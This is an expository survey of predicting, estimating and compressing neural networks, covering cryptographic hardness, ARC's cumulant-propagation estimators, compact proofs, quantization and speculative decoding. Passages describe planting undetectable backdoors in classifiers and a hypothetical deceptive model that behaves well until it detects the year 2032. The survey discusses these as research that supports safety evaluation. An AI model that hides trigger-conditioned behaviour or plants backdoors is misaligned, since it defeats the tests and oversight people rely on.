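One of Anthropic's papers contains a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient, in quasi-polynomial time. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that an independent group of cryptographers found even 2^1000 quantum operations far too few to break the smallest versions of the current encryption standards, which makes the attack irrelevant to practical security. But the theorems about learning concern how running times grow, so a quasi-polynomial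 algorithm is a serious problem for them. Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram showed in 2021 that quantum computers can't learn TC0 in polynomial time if ring-LWE, a structured lattice problem, is hard. The new algorithm solves some variants of ring-LWE. This doesn't refute an assumption that rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, but it makes that assumption harder to trust.

Qian's theorem uses general lattices, which need not have any such structure. Anthropic found no attack on these, and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company's other three papers increased its confidence in them. An earlier threat was a draft Daniel Simon posted in August, which claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to LWE but only sketched several of its proofs. fprox later added the answer "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum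 Cryptography Broken?*

In early December 2026, then, all three assumptions still stood, with factoring and Diffie–Hellman hard only for ordinary computers.

### What changes when someone has the weights

If any of these assumptions is true, membership in TC0 does not make a function learnable from its outputs. The function can still have a predictor that takes little computation. Take the Naor–Reingold function with inputs of 256 bits, a q of 256 bits and a p of 2,048 bits. Anyone with its key, which is about 8 kilobytes long, can compute any output with fewer than 800 multiplications of large numbers. The function has a short description, takes little work and has low latency, but someone who sees only its answers cannot predict it. If a 7-billion-weight network computed this function, someone who found the key in the weights could replace billions of operations with a few hundred multiplications.

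Conversely, a function can be learnable from examples even though the learned predictor needs as much computation as the original network. Black-box prediction, which uses only the network's answers, is a separate problem from white-box prediction, which uses its weights.

Obfuscation researchers study whether reading a program must reveal more than running it. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite any program so that its code reveals no more than its answers to queries. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They used a program C that outputs a secret β on one secret input α and 0 on everything else. A second program D takes code and checks whether it turns α into β. Anyone who has code for C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. Someone who can only query C has almost no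 chance of finding α and has no code to give D. Barak and colleagues combined the two into single programs that always leak something through their code. Under a standard assumption, such programs exist even in TC0, so for some functions, reading a network's weights must reveal more than querying it.

For other functions, having the program's code may not help. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that two programs of the same size that compute the same function become indistinguishable after obfuscation. Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, and Jain, Lin and Sahai based a construction on well-studied assumptions in 2021. Suppose we pad a short program with useless code until it is very long, and then obfuscate it. Any method that could recover the short program from the result could also recover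 it from the obfuscated form of any other program of that length for the same function. Combined with the obfuscator, it would be a general method for shrinking programs, which probably doesn't exist. A network could therefore have an equivalent that takes much less compute but that nobody can find, even with all the weights. Some of the assumptions behind the 2021 construction fail against quantum computers, and the known methods make programs far too large and slow to use on a language model.

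### Are these functions too contrived to matter?

A network can't learn a pseudorandom function by gradient training on examples of its inputs and outputs alone. Gradient training is an efficient learning method, so if it could produce a network that predicts f_k from examples of f_k, it could be used to distinguish f_k from a random function, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. This partly supports the objection that trained networks should never contain such functions, because cryptographers design them to be unpredictable, while training fits a network to data with some regularity.

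Training can teach a model to compute a cipher if the key is visible. A model that sees keys, inputs and outputs together, or a description of the algorithm, only has to learn an ordinary computation. Once it has learned the steps, an operator can put a new key in its hidden instructions, and users who lack the key can't predict the answers computed with it. A model that can run code only needs to call a standard cipher. These methods make particular answers unpredictable, but the rest of the model's behaviour may or may not be predictable.

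A person can also deliberately build such a function into a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) uses digital signatures to alter a classifier so that its owner can change its answer to any input by making a small, secret adjustment to the input. Under standard assumptions, someone who can only query the classifier cannot efficiently find an input on which its answer differs from the original classifier's.

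Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) proved in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with two hidden layers stay hard to learn on normally distributed inputs even after random noise is added to their weights. So the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. But no theorem covers networks trained from a random start on real data. Language models do predict much of each other's text because they learn from similar data, and the outputs of a pseudorandom function could not be predicted this way. The cryptographic results therefore don't rule out learning to predict most of what a trained model writes.

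## Can averages and rare outputs be predicted without running the network?

A function's average output can be easy to predict even when its individual outputs are not. An efficient observer without the key can't predict single output bits of a pseudorandom function, but knows without computing anything that very nearly half of them are 1, because a noticeable imbalance would distinguish the function from a random one.

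*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) makes a related point about Wolfram's computational irreducibility. The idea has several precise versions, and each rules out only predictions that meet a maximal standard: one algorithm that is right in every case, a method that stays faster however long the process runs, or an answer with no error. No real forecast meets such standards. Weather forecasters are rated on a scale, often by the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. If it rains for ten days and a forecaster predicts rain on six of them and sun on four, always with 60% confidence, the score is 0.48, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. The same forecasts with 90% confidence score 0.66, which is worse than saying 50% every day.

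Irreducibility is compatible with useful predictions, but researchers still have to find out which statistics of a network can be computed with less work than running it many times.

### The average output of a random network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has solved one case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies a ReLU to every number. A last matrix produces the outputs. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 2/n. The task is to take the weights θ of one such network and estimate its average output over random inputs,

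$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim N(0,I_n)}\,[M_\theta(x)],$$

where every coordinate of x is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. A mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. At fixed depth, with n neurons per layer, each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is on the order of n²/ε² operations. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, one run takes about 655,000 operations, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. Each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs.

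### One layer by hand

Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. A simple version tracks only the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a first layer whose two neurons receive x₁ and 0.28x₁ + 0.96x₂:

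1. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.28.
2. The average of a ReLU over such a Gaussian is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The average of its square is 0.5, so each neuron's output has variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
3. To get the new covariance, multiply the old one by the average slope of each ReLU, which is ½ because half the inputs are positive. This gives 0.28 × ½ × ½ = 0.07. The exact value is 0.076.
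4. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. Its input has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.542. If we treat this input as Gaussian, its average after the ReLU is √0.542 × 0.399 = 0.294.

The true average is 0.239. Leaving out the covariance would have given 0.329, so tracking it helped, but a sizeable error remains. Most of it comes from step 4. Both first-layer neurons are off at the same time about 30% of the time, which makes their difference exactly 0, so the distribution of the difference is far from Gaussian. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of such terms, and by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian. The error in step 3 also shrinks, because the covariance between two different neurons is typically on the order of 1/√n.

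A neuron's variance doesn't shrink in this way. Using the shortcut in step 3 for the variances too would have given 0.25 instead of 0.341, in a network of any width. The algorithm therefore computes variances (and similar terms at higher orders) separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

### Higher orders and the conditions on ε

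Means and covariances are the first two orders of statistics called cumulants. Third-order cumulants describe dependence among three neurons that means and covariances miss, and higher orders do the same for larger groups. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so the higher orders measure how far a layer's activations are from Gaussian. Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the mean squared error to O(1/n^K).

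A table of cumulants of order K has n^K entries, and passing it through a weight matrix takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations. From the third order on, a factorised form of the table saves a factor of n. With this form, Wu and colleagues prove that a mean squared error of ε² takes on the order of

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling.

The theorem requires ε² to be at most on the order of 1/n², so it applies only when the target is at least as accurate as an average over about n² samples, or about 65,000 for n = 256. For looser targets, the method is not proved to need less computation than sampling. ε also cannot shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, because K would then have to grow without limit. The error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network that someone has chosen. It also assumes that depth stays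 fixed as width grows, and it covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the authors expect the proof to extend beyond polynomials.

### How well it works

The experiments did use ReLU networks. With four hidden layers and width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

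Depth is the method's main weakness. The mean squared error is conjectured to grow like (L/n)^K, and measurements roughly agree. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16 when K is 4, whereas sampling error, relative to the output's variance, doesn't depend on depth. The method also has trouble with narrow networks, where a higher K can make the estimate worse.

The advantage is also measured in operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. The operation count leaves out redundant work that the current code does but a better implementation would avoid, so the factor of 100 is partly a prediction about future software.

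### Events too rare to sample

Sampling works worst for rare outputs. If an event has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and if they catch it once, the estimate will be 100 times too high. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains why such events matter for safety, using the example of a deceptive AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before 2032 would never show the failure, and after that it would no longer be rare.

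A distribution gives probabilities even for events that nobody has seen. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65, it exceeds 3 about twice in a million cases. But tail probabilities are very sensitive to the distribution's exact width and shape. A standard deviation of 0.70 would make the event more than four times as likely. A slight skew can change the probability just as much, so a good estimate also needs the higher cumulants.

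Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. Third-order propagation, using about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs, had a relative error of under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. It was more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million. One alternative fitted a Gaussian to sampled values of the neuron's input. Another also fitted the skew, which helped, but computing the skew from the weights was more accurate than estimating it from samples. For the rarest events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

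### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that sampling never has an inherent advantage. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a network or program with parameters θ, whose input consists of a context c and a random part x. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most about as long as θ itself, such that for every ε

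$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

and G takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of M_θ, up to a constant factor. The right-hand side is the squared error of averaging 1/ε² samples. Without the context, π could simply state the answer. With it, π would have to list an answer for every context, and there is no room for that.

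G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G's estimates can't rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a function has n-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred random inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, since those hundred inputs are the only known exceptions.

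An example shows why such a cautious method might still keep up. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough calculation suggests 50%. If the outputs were 2^100 independent coin flips, their average would differ from one half by only about 2^(−51), so the missing percentage point must have a cause. Some gates may share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and π can include this fact. Or only ten of the input bits may matter, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. That case has no deeper explanation, but G can check all the combinations itself.

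The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems. Besides random MLPs, ARC reports mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling for the volume shared by random half-spaces, the permanent of a random matrix of plus and minus ones, and the share of assignments that satisfy a random CNF formula (an estimate, unlike the exact counts from October 2026). None of these estimators needed an explanation, because random instances have no special structure. The results support the principle for typical parameters but give little evidence that it holds for all parameters.

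A circuit with an average of 49% and no short explanation would refute the principle. But proving that no such explanation exists would be very hard, and would first require a definition of "mechanistic". ARC also has a more testable version, in which an algorithm must find π by monitoring the network's training, in about the time the training takes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one ARC researcher, says that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation. It says that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

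### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Since the paper appeared in May 2026, a public contest has tested these methods on deeper networks. ARC ran it with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants submitted programs that estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed number of operations. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to use it.

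In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model, describes several strong entries that replaced random inputs with about 66,000 directions spread very evenly through the input space, each used together with its opposite. These entries also skipped neurons that almost never switched on. In one team's tests, ordinary random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of an evenly spread set of this kind.

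The same team also built a mechanistic estimator that compresses the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. At layer 32 its squared error was 77% lower than that of Wu and colleagues' third-order method, but still 7.94 times that of the even design. It used about 0.5 billion operations by the census's count, under 1% of the budget, which was little computation for its accuracy. The rest of the budget was hard to turn into a smaller error, because at this depth higher orders quickly require much more computation without adding much accuracy.

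This result counts against the expectation that methods without sampling would win on networks of the contest's shape, at least with current algorithms. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which keeps the depth fixed as the width grows. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in the contest, compared with 1/64 in the paper's main experiment.

Combinations of sampling and mechanistic estimation did well. The team with the even design used a mechanistic estimate of layer 9 to correct its samples, which reduced the final error by 17.6% in its tests. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower (1,024 by 16) to give cumulant methods a better chance. One entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weights a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. It reports a result about 25% better than its baseline, using 9% of the allowed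 operations.

### From random to trained networks

Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order cumulants matter most. This holds in a random network, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how quickly this gets difficult. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers, where the second-largest is just the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two outputs, and this difference is made up of a few linear pieces. The sign is always right except in two pieces, where the coefficients of the two numbers agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only inside a thin wedge that covers about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in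 13,000, of all inputs, which matches the measured error rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to group the pieces and did about as well as sampling. For one with 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%, ARC worked out what several neurons compute, such as the largest number seen so far, but couldn't turn this into a competitive estimate of the accuracy. ARC has posed this as an open challenge and would consider a solution a major breakthrough.

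For larger networks, ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice". In the principle, π plays this role. The advice would specify which high-order cumulants to track, and an algorithm would update it after every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. The advice could be a structured probability distribution under which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. Such a distribution would also be a compressed description of the weights.

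ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated, because a network might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose training tried many settings of the weights until the function's output had some special pattern, and the later layers depended on that pattern. The weights could still look random, so compressing them would miss the pattern. The advice would have to compress the function's output instead.

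Obfuscation is a related obstacle that could make studying the finished weights hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Another gap, listed in the ARC researcher's overview, is that the prompts people send to a chatbot don't follow a known formula like the Gaussian inputs here, so someone would have to estimate their distribution from examples.

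### Proofs of accuracy

A proof gives a bound that is certain to hold, unlike an estimate, which can be wrong without warning. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation such proofs require. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

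The simplest proof runs the network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs of four numbers from 0 to 63, and finds an accuracy of more than 99%. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the network works. For example, its attention gives more weight to larger numbers, so a proof can group many inputs together and check only the worst case in each group. Proofs whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size guarantee an accuracy above 90%. Shorter ones guarantee around 80%, and the shortest guarantee less than 50%.

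The bounds get looser because each simplification leaves small errors with no visible pattern, and a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign. If there are 10,000 errors of size 0.001, the worst case is a total of 10. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A mechanistic estimator can treat such errors as independent. This can make it far more accurate than a proof of similar length, but it can also make it fail on a network whose errors are not independent.

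In a later paper, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross applied compact proofs to networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

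## How far can trained networks be compressed or imitated at lower cost?

Trained networks can be compressed more than the typical circuits in Shannon's counting argument, and engineers routinely store them at a third of their original size or less. How small a copy can be depends on whether it must match the network's exact outputs, most of its next tokens, or only its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

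### Bits per weight

Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and 7 for the digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the weights. Some are far more common than others, so an exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information. Giving the common ones shorter codes cuts the model's file to about 70% of its original size, or roughly 11 bits per weight. The 14-gigabyte network from the earlier examples would be less than 10 gigabytes and produce exactly the same outputs.

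The remaining bits hardly compress. *NeuralZip* (2026) measured about 6.97 bits of information in the seven digit bits. But this measure counts only how often each value occurs, so it can't detect patterns across weights. Pseudorandom weights generated from a 256-bit seed would look just as incompressible.

To make the copy smaller still, engineers have to change the weights. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values, for example 16 values in a 4-bit copy. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest copies that meet either of two standards. The looser one is to keep at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score. The stricter one compares the probabilities p(v) and q(v) that the original and the copy give to each possible next token v after the same text. Their overlap,

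$$\sum_v \min\bigl(p(v),q(v)\bigr),$$

must average at least 98.5% or 99%, depending on the model. If the original gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the copy gives each 50%, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%.

| Model | Bits per weight to match next-token probabilities | Bits per weight to match benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.70 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.98 | 3.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.19 | 3.30 |
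| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.55 | 3.59 |

The averages for Qwen3.5-27B leave out some layers that stayed at 16 bits. For Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, Helcig and colleagues also compared the most likely next token at 6,531 positions. The 5.70-bit copy matched the original at 98.1% of them. Most of the differences were synonyms or punctuation, and none introduced a factual error.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Its figures imply that plain rounding to 4 bits typically changes between 4% and 19% of next-token choices, depending on the model and the text. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% change.

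The study also covers pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Two pruning methods changed nearly the same share of one model's token choices on school maths problems, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8. Agreement with the original model and benchmark accuracy therefore need to be measured separately.

### A lower limit from stored strings

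Some trained networks provably have no very short description. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits and a string carries 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict its training strings better than chance only by storing information about them.

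A standard coding method can measure how much a network has stored. It uses the network's predictions to write a string of probability P in about log(1/P) bits. If a 704-bit string takes only 4 bits, the network has stored the other 700. Morris and colleagues added up these savings for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing. For a network with 6.86 million weights, the total reached about 2.51 × 10^7 bits, the content of some 35,700 strings. This is 3.65 bits per weight, close to their overall estimate of 3.6.

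Suppose this network has a description of D bits. That description, followed by the shortened codes for the strings, would let us reconstruct the dataset. The codes save 2.51 × 10^7 bits, so if D were smaller than that, the dataset would have a description shorter than its own length. By the counting argument, random data almost never has one. Ignoring the fixed length of the decoding program, D must therefore be at least about 2.51 × 10^7 bits, or 3.1 megabytes.

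The argument applies to any copy that makes the same predictions on those strings, whatever its design. It leaves a lot of room for compression, because the network's 16-bit weights take up 13.7 megabytes. Like the counting argument, it doesn't limit the work of a machine with stored tables.

The capacity per weight depends on what the network stores and how it trains:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for synthetic facts.
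- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits with random labels.

These experiments may underestimate the true capacity, because training doesn't always make the best use of the weights. But the measured capacities are all far below 16 bits per weight, and when Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

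The lower limit on description length is harder to establish for a network trained on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds a network's capacity, the network stores less about individual texts and begins to learn patterns that many texts share. The 7-billion-weight model would need a description of at least 3.2 gigabytes if it were full of random strings at 3.6 bits per weight. Nobody knows how much of a real language model's capacity holds such incompressible information, so the length of its shortest description is also unknown.

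A copy with 3.3 bits per weight cannot preserve everything in a network that has stored 3.65 bits per weight. Qwen3.5-27B still kept its benchmark scores at 3.3 bits, so either it had stored less than that or the benchmarks didn't detect what it lost. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) reports losses that ordinary tests would mostly miss. Sasi gave small language models the first half of passages they had memorized in training and checked whether they reproduced the second half word for word. After 4-bit quantization, a model with 1 billion weights reproduced 72% of the passages it had reproduced at 16 bits, and a model with 410 million weights reproduced only 27%. The larger model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts general text, rose by only 4%.

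### Fewer operations per token

Rounding the weights makes a model faster but doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. The quantized copies made by Helcig and colleagues still used every weight for every token, but they generated 1.7 to 3.7 times as much text per second on each chip, largely because the chips had less data to move.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Some layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a routing function picks a few of them for each token. The network in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion weights but uses about 1 billion per token, with 8 of 128 experts active. This takes about 2 × 10^9 operations per token, compared with 2.8 × 10^10 if all the weights were active. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the experts still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones.

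A mixture-of-experts network takes many parameters to describe but relatively little computation to run, like a stored table. A predictor can't save computation by skipping the inactive experts, because the network already skips them.

Researchers have looked for similar savings in ordinary networks. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for the current token, a program can skip the multiplications by its outgoing weights without changing the result. Many current models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly 0, so skipping neurons with small outputs changes the result slightly. *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026) applies the same idea inside experts.

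### A model with the same score is not an emulator

Distillation reduces computation further by training a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher". It often raises the student's score much more than its agreement with the teacher. In an image-classification experiment from *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a student trained without the teacher disagreed with it on 26.4% of images. Distillation reduced this only to 23.5% and raised the student's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.3%.

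The student's limited capacity can't fully explain why it disagrees with its teacher, because *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement stays below 100% even when the two have the same design. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well while its predictions differ substantially from the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a score retained from teacher to student should not be the default evidence that distillation has worked.

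Two models that each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly can disagree on as many as 400, if their mistakes fall on different questions. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who found that even a compressed copy of a model can match the original's accuracy while many of its answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A falling price for a given benchmark score therefore shows that cheaper models can be equally good at the test, but not that anyone can predict a particular model's answers for less than it costs to run it.

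### Forecasting one property of an answer

Someone who needs only one fact about a model's answer can sometimes predict that fact without generating the answer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, studied an 8-billion-weight model that writes an explanation before it chooses an answer. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual choice from the vector at the last token of the prompt, after layer 18 of 32. The system uses the prediction only when the probe's confidence is above a threshold, which they set so that such predictions were right at least 90% of the time on separate validation questions. Otherwise the model writes its explanation as usual.

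Across 27 datasets, this reduced the number of forward passes by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The small loss in accuracy overstates how well the probe imitates the model. Ashok and May found that the probe's wrong forecasts tend to fall on questions the model would also have got wrong, so a different answer there does little harm to the score.

The same method can predict whether a model will refuse a request. On a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the probe made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those were correct. It did worse on formatting errors and long answers. The model must still process the whole prompt through at least 18 layers, so the saving comes mainly from not having to generate the response.

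Two newer methods extend the range of forecasts. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the internal activity a model will have while answering, before it produces the first token, and uses this forecast to predict behaviour such as deception. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) predicts from a single run how consistently a reasoning model would behave across reruns of the same prompt. Measuring this consistency directly takes dozens to hundreds of new runs per prompt, but with this method such runs are needed only to train the forecaster, so they count as preprocessing.

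The exact wording is much harder to predict. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead in general text no better than a guess based on word frequency.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding combines a cheap, unreliable imitator with the original model to get the original's output sooner. Each round has four steps:

1. A small model drafts the next few tokens, for example five.
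2. The large model processes all five in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at each position. This is possible because the drafted tokens are already there to read.
3. The program checks the draft from left to right. If the large model always picks its most likely token, a drafted token has to match that choice. If it samples, the program accepts a drafted token v with probability p(v)/q(v), or always if this ratio is above 1. Here p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's.
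4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and takes a replacement from the large model's corrected probabilities. If the whole draft passes, the same forward pass also supplies one extra token.

In the earlier example, the large model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the small one gives it 50%. The program accepts every drafted "yes", which covers 50% of cases. It accepts a drafted "no" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 60%, which covers another 30%. In the remaining 20%, it replaces "no" with "yes", so "yes" comes out 70% of the time, exactly matching the large model's probability. The acceptance rate is 80%, which equals the overlap between the two models' probabilities.

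On school maths problems, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that a 70-billion-weight model accepted 75% of the tokens drafted by a model with 1 billion. An 8-billion-weight model accepted 81% of the drafts from one with 0.6 billion. If each drafted token passes with probability α, a draft has k tokens, and one step of the small model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the expected speed-up is

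$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{(1-\alpha)(kc+1)}.$$

With α = 0.8 and k = 4, each round produces about 3.4 tokens. Liu and colleagues estimated c at 12.5% for the first pair and 37.5% for the second, which would give speed-ups of 2.2 and 1.3 respectively.

More recent drafters are faster, partly because they also read the large model's internal vectors, so they could not work without it. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (October 2026), Zhou, Nie and colleagues reported about 4.7 tokens per round and a 3.2-fold speed-up for their best general design on Qwen3-8B, with one request at a time. The design produced about 6 tokens per round on the more predictable half of their tasks and about 3.4 on the less predictable half. *MMFlash* (2026) reports 1.17-fold to 3.72-fold speed-ups for models that also process images.

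None of this reduces the large model's work. Zhou and colleagues had the large model check 16 tokens in each round, of which about 4.7 ended up in the text. At that rate, our 7-billion-weight network would perform about 2.2 × 10^11 operations per round, while generating the same 4.7 tokens in the ordinary way would take 6.6 × 10^10. Even with a perfect drafter, every token would pass through the large model once.

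The waiting time falls because a chip that serves one request spends most of its time loading weights. At 3 terabytes per second, loading 14 gigabytes takes about 4.7 milliseconds, whether the chip then processes one token or 16. On a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, the arithmetic for 16 tokens takes only 0.2 milliseconds. With 64 requests at once, the arithmetic for checking 16 tokens per request takes 14 milliseconds, which is longer than loading the weights. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with that many requests, the speed-up fell to between 0.98 and 1.10. Checking only 8 tokens per request kept it at about 1.4 to 1.5. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) describes a further slowdown in mixture-of-experts models, where the chip has to load more weights because different drafted tokens may need different experts.

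### Rare inputs and long outputs

A copy can agree with the original network on 99% of test inputs and still fail completely on any type of input that makes up less than 1% of the test. Compression seems to harm performance on rare material first. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still use a rare word from the prompt in a sentence but could no longer define it, though they could still define common words. It cites a study in which quantization changed the answers a model was least confident about three to eleven times as often as its confident ones.

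Even a low rate of disagreement makes a copy unlikely to reproduce a long output exactly. If a copy agrees with the original on 98.1% of tokens, and disagreements are independent, the chance that the two write the same 100 tokens is about 15%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 200 million. Felicio found that disagreements tend to cluster, so the true chances are somewhat better, but once one token differs, the two models are continuing different texts.

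The same network can produce different outputs when its arithmetic is implemented differently. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) ran one 8-bit model on two implementations that round intermediate results slightly differently. The highest-scoring token differed at 4.7% of positions, almost always where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Requiring an emulator to match the network more closely than this makes little sense unless the hardware and software are also fixed.

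Some of these differences matter more than others. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit copy of a reasoning model with the original on maths problems. The two models differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can change direction. Helcig and colleagues' benchmark-matched copy of Qwen3-8B produced 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, while the 5.70-bit copy produced no more.
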